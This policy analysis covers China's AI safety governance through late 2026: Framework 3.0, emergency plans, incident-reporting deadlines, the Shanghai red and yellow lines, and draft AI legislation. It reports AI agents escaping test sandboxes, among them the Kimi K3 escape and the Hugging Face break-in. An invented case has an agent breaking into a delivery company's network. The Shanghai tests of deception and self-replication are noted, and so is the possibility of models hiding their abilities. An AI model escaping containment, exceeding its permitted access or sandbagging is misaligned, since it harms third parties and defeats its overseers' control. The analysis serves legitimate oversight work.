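The framework also has a section on a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under official supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This differs from the technical sandboxes that models escaped from in 2026, which are isolated computer environments.

TC260 wanted this arrangement to give new technology room for mistakes and corrections. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, praised it in similar terms in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The arrangement makes sense for a delivery robot on a closed street, where a mistake might mean a lost parcel. For a model that could attack outside networks, it makes sense only if supervisors can also contain the model, because a mistake may be impossible to correct. The framework's principles call for timely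 action against risks to national security and human survival, so the room for mistakes is meant to have limits.

### What companies may still ignore

The law does not require companies to follow Framework 3.0. In the Chinese version of his television interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen called the document a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use to supervise companies. He also expected companies that follow it to gain customers' trust. Both incentives work best for visible products. A laboratory testing an unreleased model has no customers to reassure, and a regulator may not know that the model exists.

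Li described a three-layer assessment system in which companies check themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This would meet much of the need for outside scrutiny. The Straits Times noted that Chinese standards already allow developers to commission outside assessments and envisage researchers testing and auditing open models. However, China had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic advocated.

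Wang Zhiwei, an official from the CAC's data and technology centre, spoke more frankly about the gaps. He told 央广网 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. These problems are more basic than a model that deliberately underperforms. If regulators still lacked routine tests for guardrails in September 2026, they probably had none for deception.

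Courts may give the voluntary texts some force. By late October the Supreme People's Court had issued an opinion on AI liability, which Yablonskaya (2026) analysed in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. For software-only generative AI, a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users, and the standard is stricter for robots and other physical systems. A judge deciding whether a developer had been careless with an agent could reasonably ask whether it had followed the May guidelines or Framework 3.0, but only after someone had been harmed and sued.

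On 16 November the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Four days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short official record of the meeting added little detail.

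## Monitoring, early warning and emergency response: what has been built

By December 2026, emergency response was much more developed than monitoring and early warning, the other two systems Xi had ordered in April 2025. Companies in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, which would cover some accidents caused by AI. Officials have been told to monitor AI safety, but the instruction doesn't specify a method. The most detailed Chinese thresholds for early warning come from researchers, and developers are not required to use them.

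### A phrase from emergency management

Monitoring, early warning and emergency response were already in the non-binding ethical norms of September 2021, 新一代人工智能伦理规范. Under the norms, those who manage AI should monitor risks systematically and have an effective warning mechanism (Article 8). Suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms, monitor their systems and be ready to help others intervene lawfully in a system (Article 17). People should be able to halt an AI system at any time (Article 3).

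The next precedent is the *National Emergency Response Plan*. The Central Committee and the State Council issued it on 25 February 2025, two months before the Politburo session on AI, to replace arrangements from 2005. Its operating chapter covers monitoring, then warning, then response. Xi's three systems follow the same order, which Chinese officials already use for floods and epidemics.

Wagner and Zhou pointed to both texts in the DigiChina forum, and the wording supports them. The emergency plan is also a more likely source for Xi's phrase than the launch document of the China AI Safety and Development Association, to which ChinaTalk compared the phrase.

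Later documents mostly repeated the phrase. Xi's January 2026 speech on future industries connected it to technology getting out of control. In September, TC260 narrowed this further in Framework 3.0, which put the phrase directly after a call to prevent "prominent risks" such as agents' behaviour getting out of control (智能体行为失控). This gave the three systems a more specific danger to address, but companies are not required to follow the framework.

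### How the general emergency system works

The 2025 plan divides emergencies into four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health events, and threats to social order such as terrorism. Incidents involving networks, data or information count as accidents, in the same class as factory explosions and nuclear accidents. The first three classes have four grades, which can be translated as especially major, major, fairly serious and ordinary. The grade depends mainly on how much harm an event does and how far it spreads.

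The grade also determines who takes charge. County officials normally handle ordinary events, cities handle fairly serious ones, and provinces handle the top two grades. A higher level steps in when a lower one can't cope, and for the worst events the central leadership can create a national command. Each type of emergency has a lead agency in Beijing, such as the National Health Commission for health emergencies and the CAC for network, data and information security.

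Information passes up through the same levels. The organisation involved must contain the problem and report it truthfully to the local authorities, who check the report and pass it on. If an event might grow into one of the top two grades, they must report it at once, whatever its current grade. Officials should also raise the level of response decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. That rule would suit an AI catastrophe well, although the text does not link it to AI.

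AI safety appears once in the plan, as the last of 22 subjects that officials should monitor. The others include infectious diseases, plant pests, unusual financial movements and network data security. The plan does not include AI in its list of emergencies or assign it a lead agency.

Most AI incidents would probably go to the CAC, because they would involve a network or false information. But if an AI system shut down part of the electricity grid, officials could treat the event as a power failure. They would know how to restore the supply, but might take much longer to ask whether the same model was running anywhere else.

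The plan allows ministries to write special plans for particular kinds of emergency, each with its own triggers and procedures. A special plan for AI would be the obvious place to define an AI emergency and name someone to handle it, but none appeared to be public by early December 2026.

### Monitoring: who watches what

The monitoring instruction goes to every locality and department, so each tends to monitor AI within the area it already supervises. The CAC receives reports of network incidents, and MIIT receives reports of data security incidents in industry and information technology under its trial emergency plan. That plan also has four grades, and it covers data that has been altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. An agent that stole a carmaker's production data could therefore trigger both procedures, but officials would learn about it only from damage it had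 already done.

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* translates a public draft that promotes services for "risk monitoring and early warning", along with testing and certification. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*, the draft provided for follow-up ethics reviews of approved AI activities, generally at least every 12 months, or every six months for activities that needed expert reconsideration, including highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health was at risk. Emergency reviews would normally take no more than 72 hours. Regulators issued a final trial version in April 2026.

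This kind of review could cover a project before anyone sells the result, unlike the filing process for public chatbots. But a committee can approve a project's ethics without measuring whether the model can break into a network. With twelve months between reviews, a developer may also release several models before the next one.

An agent needs minute-by-minute monitoring, which only the company running it can provide. TC260's Framework 3.0 treats real-time monitoring as one of three barriers between an agent's faulty reasoning and real damage, along with limits on its behaviour and isolation from outside networks. The May 2026 guidelines on agents also call for developers to detect and block improper behaviour, but neither document requires such monitoring.

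In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin proposed a supervision platform, which suggests that he found the existing arrangements inadequate. He could already draw on incident reports and filings. The published rules don't provide for regular measurement of what the most capable models can do before an accident happens. Some Chinese researchers make such measurements, but no published rule requires developers to take part or to send the results to the state.

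### Early warning: the red and yellow lines

An early warning system needs thresholds for action. The association proposed such thresholds only in the English version of its launch document, but one of its members, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has since developed its own.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) set out the idea behind them two months before the association's launch. It proposed a "yellow line", a level of ability at which a model may be close to unacceptable danger. Models below the line would need only basic tests, while those above it would need stricter safeguards. The proposal was meant to complement the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic. It depends on scientists agreeing which abilities are dangerous and where the boundary lies, and the paper presents that agreement as still to be reached.

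In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It considers three things together: the environment in which people deploy a model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. The same hacking skill is less worrying in a model that a few researchers run offline than in one that criminals can download. A yellow line serves as the early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Between them the two lines create three zones:

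- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

Shanghai AI Lab then tested recent models against the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research.

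These tests cover the severe harms that the generative AI standard leaves out, and they are good evidence that Chinese institutions can run frontier evaluations. But the reassuring result on cyberattack no longer held about thirteen months later, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The 2025 tests may have been accurate for the models of the time, since models improved greatly in between. An early warning system has to repeat its tests about as often as new models are released, and the tests have to be hard enough to detect the improvement.

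In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of its test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The new version reduced the seven areas to five, made the cyberattack scenarios harder and added tests of measures to lower the risks. It came seven months after the previous report, which is shorter than the general 12-month interval in the draft ethics measures but slightly longer than the six months for activities that needed expert reconsideration.

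Developers have also begun to take part. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach in November to models that anyone can download. Five of its eight named contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), which develops the GLM models. A threshold that a leading developer helped write is more likely to affect a release than one written by outsiders, but the developer may also have an interest in where it is set.

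The state has its own colour-coded warnings, but they measure something different.

| | National emergency plan | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | Blue, yellow, orange, red | Green, yellow, red |
| What sets the colour | How urgent an approaching event is, how it is developing and the harm it may do | What a model can do, where people use it and who might misuse it |
| Who sets it | Governments, using official standards | Researchers or the developer |
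| Possible action | Evacuations, closures, suspension of business | Stronger safeguards, or suspension of the model |
| Published criteria for AI | None in the plan | Several risk areas, with test results |
| Force | Binds officials | Voluntary |

The two schemes could be used together. The emergency plan allows officials to lawfully suspend work and production after a warning, which in principle could include work at a data centre. The State Council or a ministry would first have to write criteria for an AI warning, and the yellow line could be one of them.

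Without that connection, a warning may not reach anyone responsible for acting on it. If the Shanghai laboratory found that a Chinese model had crossed a red line, its framework would call for the developer to stop. The laboratory could tell officials, who would probably listen because of its standing. But no public rule specifies which office should receive such a warning, how quickly it must decide, or whether it may order the developer to keep the model offline.

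### Emergency response: incident reports within hours

The strongest rules on response come from cybersecurity. The CAC released its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to network operators in China, including AI companies. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main reporting duties were already in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. The measures added a common procedure with deadlines, so they are better described as tightening the existing system than as creating a new one for AI.

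An operator first grades the incident. It must report any incident graded "fairly serious" or higher within the limits set out in the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (China Law Library's English translation).

| Operator | First report due | First recipient | Onward report to national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The responsible cybersecurity authority and the police | Within half an hour, for the top two grades |
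| Central government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours | Their own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, for the top two grades |
| All others | 4 hours | The provincial CAC office | Within 1 hour |

The first report should describe the affected systems, the damage, the likely cause and any clues about the attacker. An operator that can't yet explain the cause may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. After fully dealing with the incident, the operator has 30 days to submit an analysis of causes, responsibility and lessons. Late or false reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties. Operators that respond properly and report on time may receive lighter penalties or none.

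Incidents are graded by the damage they cause. According to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an incident reaches the highest grade if, for example, it affects more than half of a province's population, leaks personal information on at least 100 million people, or causes direct losses above 100 million yuan (about $15 million). Grading by damage is a sensible way to decide how many officials to alert, but it works badly as a warning about AI. If a model escaped from its test environment, entered a stranger's server and read one unimportant file, the incident would probably fall below the reporting threshold, though safety researchers would want to know about it immediately.

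TC260 also has an emergency guide for generative AI. The committee opened a draft for 13 days of public comment on 18 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* (2024). Xi's call for an emergency response system came four months later, so it can't have prompted the guide. The final version is dated 15 September 2025 in China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), and TC260 released it a week later.

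In its guide, TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that their severity depends partly on the importance of the service and its data, and on the losses to the business. The guide also covers management measures and technical methods for handling an incident, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) mentions only content control in its headline but acknowledges that the guide also deals with cyberattacks. The guide is voluntary and written for services, so a laboratory would have to adapt it for an unreleased model.

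The Emergency Response Law applies more widely. It bans delaying, falsifying or concealing reports, or telling others to do so, according to China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies*. The NPC Standing Committee amended the law on 6 November 2026, in a decision that changed fifteen laws. Its only change to the Emergency Response Law was to replace "county-level" with "provincial-level" in one phrase of Article 29, which covers planning for the emergency system. None of the changes to the fifteen laws mentions AI.

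Lawmakers thus amended the law in a year of AI break-ins without adding anything about them. This is only weak evidence of reluctance, because the decision made routine updates. Most of its other changes reduce local governments' planning work or replace references to old environmental laws with the name of a new code.

### One break-in, hour by hour

An invented case shows how the parts of the system work together. A developer in Hangzhou tests an unreleased coding agent by telling it to find flaws in a practice website, but someone has left the test machine connected to the internet. The agent breaks into the network of a delivery company in Wuhan and copies the records of two million customers. The delivery company later grades the incident as fairly serious.

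| Time | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The developer measures the agent's hacking ability and reports it | Missing |
| Hour 0 | The agent leaves the test environment and enters the database | |
| Hour 3 | The developer notices and stops the agent | Voluntary under the AI texts |
| Hour 3 | The developer warns the delivery company | No clear duty |
| Hour 9 | The delivery company finds the intrusion and grades it | Binding |
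| Hour 13 | Deadline for its report to the provincial CAC office | Binding |
| Hour 14 | Deadline for the province's report to the national CAC | Binding |
| Hour 37 | Deadline for remaining details, counted from the first report | Binding |
| Day 5 | The delivery company finishes dealing with the incident | |
| Day 35 | Deadline for its full analysis | Binding |
| No date | Someone tests the model again and warns other users | Missing |

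The victim remains unaware of the break-in for six hours after the developer learns of it. The CAC's measures define an incident as harm to an operator's networks, systems or data, so the duty to report falls most naturally on the delivery company. The developer might also have to report if the escape damaged its own systems. Operators must also tell the police at once about possible crimes, but lawyers could argue about whether an unintended break-in is a crime.

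The national emergency plan is broader on this point because it makes the organisation "involved" responsible for reporting, a term that fits the developer. But the plan covers only sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society. A developer that had already stopped the agent could convince itself that an incident involving two million delivery addresses did not qualify.

The delivery company will try to explain the cause, but its logs may show only an intruder using an address in Hangzhou. If the developer keeps quiet, the CAC could receive every report on time and still not learn for weeks that the intruder was an AI agent. The developer has some reason to come forward, because it has been promised lighter penalties, but it also has reason to wait in case nobody traces the agent.

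Small changes to the facts would greatly change the reporting duties. If the agent had entered a power company that counts as critical infrastructure, the first report would be due by hour 10, and national officials would learn of a major incident within another half hour. If the delivery company had hired the developer to maintain its systems, their contract would have to require the developer to report the incident to the company. If the victim had been in Singapore, it would have had no duty to report to the CAC, and the Chinese developer might have had none either. The Kimi K3 escape was a case of this last kind, because the test environment belonged to a British institute.

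After the reports arrive, provincial authorities could try to use their power over network hazards against the developer. They could easily justify an order to disconnect the test machine. It is less certain that they could order the developer to delay the model's release until someone outside the company had tested it.

Time matters most if the developer has already published the model's weights. The developer could correct its own version on the first day, but thousands of other users would still be running the version that broke into the delivery company. They would need a public warning. The measures give the CAC a month-long process for learning from an incident, but do not require anyone to issue such a warning.

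## The plan for a national AI law, 2023 to November 2026

A national AI law could require developers to test unreleased models and to warn other users when a published model proves dangerous. The State Council first listed an AI law in 2023, but by early December 2026 China still had none, and no official draft appeared to be public. In April 2025 Xi asked officials to speed up work on AI laws and regulations. If the state follows Party direction, work on the national law should have advanced after that.

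### The law's place in the annual plans

Each year the State Council lists the bills it intends to send to the legislature and names the body drafting each one. It also lists a larger number of bills that it is only preparing. The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023) has 17 bills in the first group and puts the draft AI law (人工智能法草案) in the second, with no drafter named. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) nonetheless reported that the draft would go to the legislature that year, which did not happen.

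| Published | Plan | What it provides on AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council | Draft AI law among the bills in preparation |
| May 2024 | State Council | The same |
| May 2024 | Legislature | Research on AI's "healthy development"; no AI law named |
| May 2025 | State Council | Draft law gone; "advance" legislation on healthy development |
| May 2025 | Legislature | Research and drafting, with review "as circumstances allow" |
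| May 2026 | State Council | "Comprehensive" legislation to be accelerated, in the preface only |
| May 2026 | Legislature | The same as in 2025 |

The State Council dropped the draft AI law from its legislative plan just after Xi had asked for speed. The notice issuing the plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), is dated 4 May, nine days after the Politburo's study session on AI. In place of the bill, the plan has one sentence on advancing AI legislation, in a paragraph on science, education and culture. Nine days was probably too short for Xi's remarks to change a plan that ministries had already negotiated. But the Party's Central Committee had approved the plan, so Party leaders evidently did not treat this particular law as urgent.

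Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, denied that the new wording was a retreat. In a May 2025 commentary that Geopolitechs translated, Zhang noted that the Stamp Tax Law and a revision of the Company Law had also dropped out of annual plans before the legislature passed them. Zhang thought the broader wording left room for a group of related laws, with a general AI law at the top and others on data, algorithms and particular uses.

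The next year's plan supports this interpretation. In China IP Law Update's translation, *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promises comprehensive AI legislation together with rules on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property and key uses. But the promise appears only in the preface, and none of the 14 bills for submission, the 28 in preparation or the 24 planned regulations is an AI law. By this measure, the project ranked lower in 2026 than in 2023.

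The legislature's own plans hardly changed. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), which its leaders finalised a week before the study session, puts AI at the end of a list of preparatory projects. It says the relevant bodies should promptly research and draft, with review to follow "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). The *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) repeats this instruction word for word. AI is not among the 34 bills that the committee scheduled for review in 2026.

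Officials were equally cautious in public. In March 2026 the legislature promised to enact a law against cross-border corruption but only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, Global Times (2026) reported. Xu Anbiao, a member of the legislature's Standing Committee, told the newspaper that balancing regulation and protection in AI law was a global problem. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, promised regulations on airspace within the year but only faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Members of the legislature had kept proposing an AI law, but Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of one in the committees' reports on the 2025 proposals.

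### The statements of July to November 2026

Officials began to speak more firmly about the law after Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Two weeks later Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" (人工智能法). TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) summarises his answer, in which he also repeated Xi's image of AI as a fine horse, so the speech probably influenced at least how the agency presented the law. In August, according to The Straits Times, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, said at a UN meeting that China was speeding up *research* on wider AI legislation. This was closer to the justice minister's wording in March.

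The planning agency's Wang Ruomeng gave the fullest description of the plan on 3 November. According to Caixin, Wang said China would review what it had learned from governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. The agency also wanted faster work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards and ethical rules for AI's whole life cycle.

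The life-cycle standards could cover models before release, but Wang placed them under the supporting rules and did not say that the general law would make them binding. The published remarks also did not include tests for dangerous abilities or special duties for the most capable models.

Wang also said the agency would monitor and give early warning of job losses, trace deepfakes and other abuses, and discourage emotional dependence on AI, Yicai (2026) reported. Wang's remarks on severe incidents were mostly about international cooperation. Wang said several AI safety incidents had occurred worldwide in 2026 and that a Chinese model had helped respond to one, probably the break-in at Hugging Face. Sina Finance (2026) quoted Wang's call for countries to coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response.

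Wang gave no date for a draft, a first reading or a vote. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, so even if it received a draft in February 2027, the usual three readings would probably last until at least June. The 2027 plans should appear earlier, around May, and Wang's promise will have had a practical result if they name a drafter for the bill and list it among those scheduled for review.

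### Licences in the scholars' drafts

No official draft is available, so the best guide to what Chinese experts have considered is an August 2023 model law by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It has no official status. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) proposes a National AI Office and a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a permit. All others would need only registration.

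The permit would apply to research and development as well as to sale, so it would cover the unreleased models that China's generative AI measures leave out. An applicant would have to submit a safety assessment and show that it had technical controls, human supervision and an emergency plan. The office would have ten working days for a first check, then 45 days to decide, which it could extend by ten days. A developer might therefore wait about ten weeks. It would have to apply again if a technical improvement changed the risks, which could happen several times a year.

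In drawing up the list, the office would consider a system's economic and social importance and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or stole it. A model that criminals might steal and use for hacking would fit these criteria, but one that broke out of a test environment on its own would fit poorly because no outsider had interfered with it.

The scholars' draft would also impose special duties on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Each developer would have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. But the draft does not define a foundation model or set a capability threshold, so a start-up with a small model might face the same duty as the country's leading laboratory.

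Some of its other provisions resemble later Party language. The scholars proposed that the National AI Office set up systems for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, 20 months before Xi asked the Politburo for the same three systems. People would have to be able to intervene in or take over any AI system on the negative list at any time. Anyone developing a listed system without a permit could be fined up to 4 percent of the previous year's revenue.

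In April 2024, legal institutes and universities published a second version. It drew a clearer line between licensing and registration to avoid overburdening the industry, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). The firm's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) describes a rival draft that seven law schools had issued a month earlier. Scholars at Zhejiang University added another proposal in October 2026.

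### Provincial and city rules as trial runs

Local legislatures have moved faster than the national one. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI regulations in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. By October 2026, the provinces of Jiangsu and Guangdong and six cities were drafting their own. Guangzhou's draft was approaching its third reading, while Hangzhou and Guangdong had only recently consulted the public. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine Outlook Weekly, presents these drafts as preparation for national legislation.

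All of them are regulations to *promote* AI, though they also combine existing duties on labelling, filing, ethics reviews and safety assessments in one text. They follow Shenzhen and Shanghai in requiring assessment and risk warnings before high-risk uses, and disclosure with later checks for other uses. The risk grade depends on the application. Nanjing and Hangzhou would also allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are uncertain.

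Outlook Weekly connected the drafts to the aim of keeping AI under human control and cited recent reports of untrustworthy behaviour by agents during training. As examples of a response, it gave rules on explanation. In Jiangsu, people could ask for an understandable explanation of an automated decision about them in areas such as health care, finance and the courts. This right would help someone who had been refused a bank loan, but it wouldn't prevent an agent from breaking out of a laboratory.

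Hangzhou's draft could matter most for frontier models, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are based there. It includes both a chapter promoting open-source AI and measures against companies that use AI as a pretext for unfair layoffs. Outlook Weekly mentions no test for dangerous abilities in any of the drafts. Local officials and experts told the magazine that questions of responsibility, citizens' rights and regulation across regions need national law. Without it, a developer could avoid a strict city's rules by moving its staff or computers elsewhere.

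### The Supreme People's Court on AI harm

The courts have begun to settle one of those questions without waiting for an AI law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with Law*. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Party newspaper article that highlights the Opinions' rules on face-swapping and voice cloning.

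The court requires victims of software-only generative AI to prove fault, though they rarely have access to the developer's test records. The 2023 model law would instead have put the burden of proof on a developer or provider that had caused damage by neglecting its duties.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works best where someone can identify the harm and trace it. A woman whose voice a fraudster has cloned can sue, but there may be no plaintiff if an AI agent enters a foreign server and leaves without causing obvious damage. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a weak deterrent.

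### Narrow rules or one law

Wang Hongyu, a senior official in the legislature's legal commission, made the most authoritative case for narrow rules in a speech four days before the July 2024 plenum opened (summarised in Geopolitechs, 2024). He argued that people should not exaggerate the risks of AI at an early stage, because too much concern for safety could leave China behind. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, a standard example of a law that held back early motor vehicles.

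He proposed applying existing laws to AI first, then letting local governments or the State Council regulate particular uses, as with connected cars. If a serious gap remained, the legislature could amend old laws or pass "small, fast, and nimble" new ones. Under this approach, the CAC finished its measure on AI companions in about four months, while the general law spent more than three years on and off the legislative plans. At a May 2026 briefing, a vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, praised narrow laws and also promised faster research on a comprehensive one, according to Huanqiu (2026).

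The best reply is that the same general-purpose model can write advertisements, advise patients and search for software flaws, so separate rules for each product leave nobody responsible for examining the model itself. Starting with visible harms also makes less sense when the first serious accident could be irreversible.

Supporters of a single law add that current statutes each cover one element, such as data or personal information. Quan Heng, a Shanghai scholar and legislator, made this argument in a 2025 proposal and noted that local rules rank too low to govern technology used across regions. A single law could also name the agency in charge and give it powers that a ministry cannot create for itself.

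However, a comprehensive law may take years and still fail to cover the most capable models. Quan's own proposal would sort AI *applications* into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-related and low-risk groups, so a laboratory's unreleased model might fall into none of them. Drafters would also have to settle copyright, employment and liability, and a dispute over any of these could delay the safety provisions.

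For frontier models, the choice between a comprehensive law and narrower rules therefore matters less than it seems. The legislature could pass a short law on these models alone, or the State Council could issue a regulation. A comprehensive law is better only if it includes a chapter on frontier models, or if officials will address frontier risk only as part of a larger law.

### What a frontier chapter would need

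Chinese texts already contain much of the material for a national AI law. The table lists the main provisions, the nearest existing proposal for each, and what drafters would have to add.

| Provision | Nearest Chinese text | What drafters would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | TC260's 2024 idea of registering systems above a threshold | A figure, and someone to update it |
| Duties before release | Permits for research in the 2023 model law | Cover for every frontier model, including internal use |
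| Tests for severe harm | The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines | Compulsory testing by people outside the company |
| Power to stop a model | The model law's suspension orders | A deadline for deciding, and results that compel action |
| Incident reports | The model law's duty to notify | Reports on escapes from laboratories with no customers |
| Penalties | The model law's fines of up to 4 percent of revenue | Fines for hiding or falsifying test results |

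The trigger for a developer's duties is the hardest provision to write. A developer knows before training begins roughly how much computing power it will use, so a computing threshold could trigger early duties such as notifying the regulator. But as training methods improve, later models below the threshold may match earlier ones above it, so the law would also need a trigger based on tested abilities. The law could leave the figures to a regulation, which officials could change without returning to the legislature.

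The wording matters for incident reporting. Under the 2023 model law, a developer that found a fault dating from the research stage would have to warn the companies offering its model and suspend the product until it had fixed the fault. This would have helped in the invented Hangzhou case, where no existing rule clearly required a warning. But only "providers", meaning those who offer AI commercially or to the public, would have to report to the government. A laboratory whose agent escaped before the model had any customers could still choose not to report the escape.

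For open models, the regulator would have to decide before the developer publishes the weights. The outside testers would need access to a version without safeguards, because criminals can remove them, and enough time and inside information to check whether the model was hiding its abilities. If the chapter allowed ten weeks for this, as the model law does for permits, Chinese developers would probably complain of losing ground to American ones. The planning agency, which also promotes the AI industry, would have to decide how much delay to accept.

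## Has Party direction made oversight broader or more focused on frontier models?

Since July 2024, China's binding AI rules have become broader, while its non-binding advice has become more focused on frontier models. Nearly every new duty on companies depends on how they offer or use a system, or on damage that has already happened. Regulators have described weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control mostly in non-binding documents. The main exception is the export controls that two ministries proposed in October 2026, which would restrict some AI technologies because of what they can do.

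### The instruments and the four tests

A frontier-focused rule applies to models based on their capabilities and covers severe harms. It applies before release and to internal use, and it binds the developer, with some outside check.

| Instrument | Trigger | Harms covered | Stage | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenum decision (2024), AI Plus opinions (2025), five-year plan (2026) | None | Unspecified, or faults of ordinary products | Mostly unspecified | Bind officials |
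| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 (2024–26) | Setting, intelligence and scale, from 2.0 on | Very wide, including weapons and loss of control | Research to everyday use | Voluntary |
| National emergency plan (2025) | Harm done or approaching | Emergencies in general; AI only as a subject to monitor | Mostly after the event | Mainly binds officials |
| Labelling measure and standard (2025) | Making or spreading content | Deception | When people make or share content | Binding |
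| National standard for generative AI (2025) | A public service | Political content, discrimination, violated rights, errors | Before launch | Recommended, but used in filing |
| Emergency guide for generative AI (2025) | An incident at a service | Harmful content, leaks, cyberattacks | Mostly after the event | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting measures (2025) | Damage to networks or data | Cybersecurity incidents | After the event | Binding |
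| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | None | Unspecified | Unspecified | A task for the state |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Type of project | Ethical and safety risks | Research onwards | Trial rules |
| Guidelines on agents (2026) | Being an agent | Improper behaviour, attacks | Development and use | Guidance |
| Security levels for assistant agents (2026) | Being an assistant agent | Attacks, untraceable actions | Mainly deployment | Voluntary |
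| AI companion measure (2026) | Type of service | Dependence, harm to minors | Public service | Binding |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | Not settled | Content, privacy, jailbreaks | Not settled | In preparation |
| Supreme People's Court opinion (2026) | Harm and, for software, fault | Whatever a victim can prove | After the event | Guides courts |
| Export controls (2026) | Listed technologies, including hacking abilities | Cyberattack, loss of technology | Before transfer abroad | Proposed, with registration under way |

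No instrument passes all four tests. The frameworks cover severe harms from the research stage onwards but are not binding. The labelling and companion measures are binding on companies but don't apply to a laboratory that has no customers. The ethics measures apply earlier but don't require anyone to measure what a model can do.

The CAC has also been willing to ease its rules on ordinary products. According to AI Safety in China, when the CAC finished the companion measure, it strengthened the protection of children but dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The industry would probably resist compulsory tests for dangerous abilities at least as much.

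### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft, by the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Those two entries would base controls on a capability, which no binding measure in the table does.

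The controls concern moving the technology abroad. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, phone apps and APIs, which let other software query a model. The ministries want more oversight when a company licenses a model abroad or someone runs it on foreign servers, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

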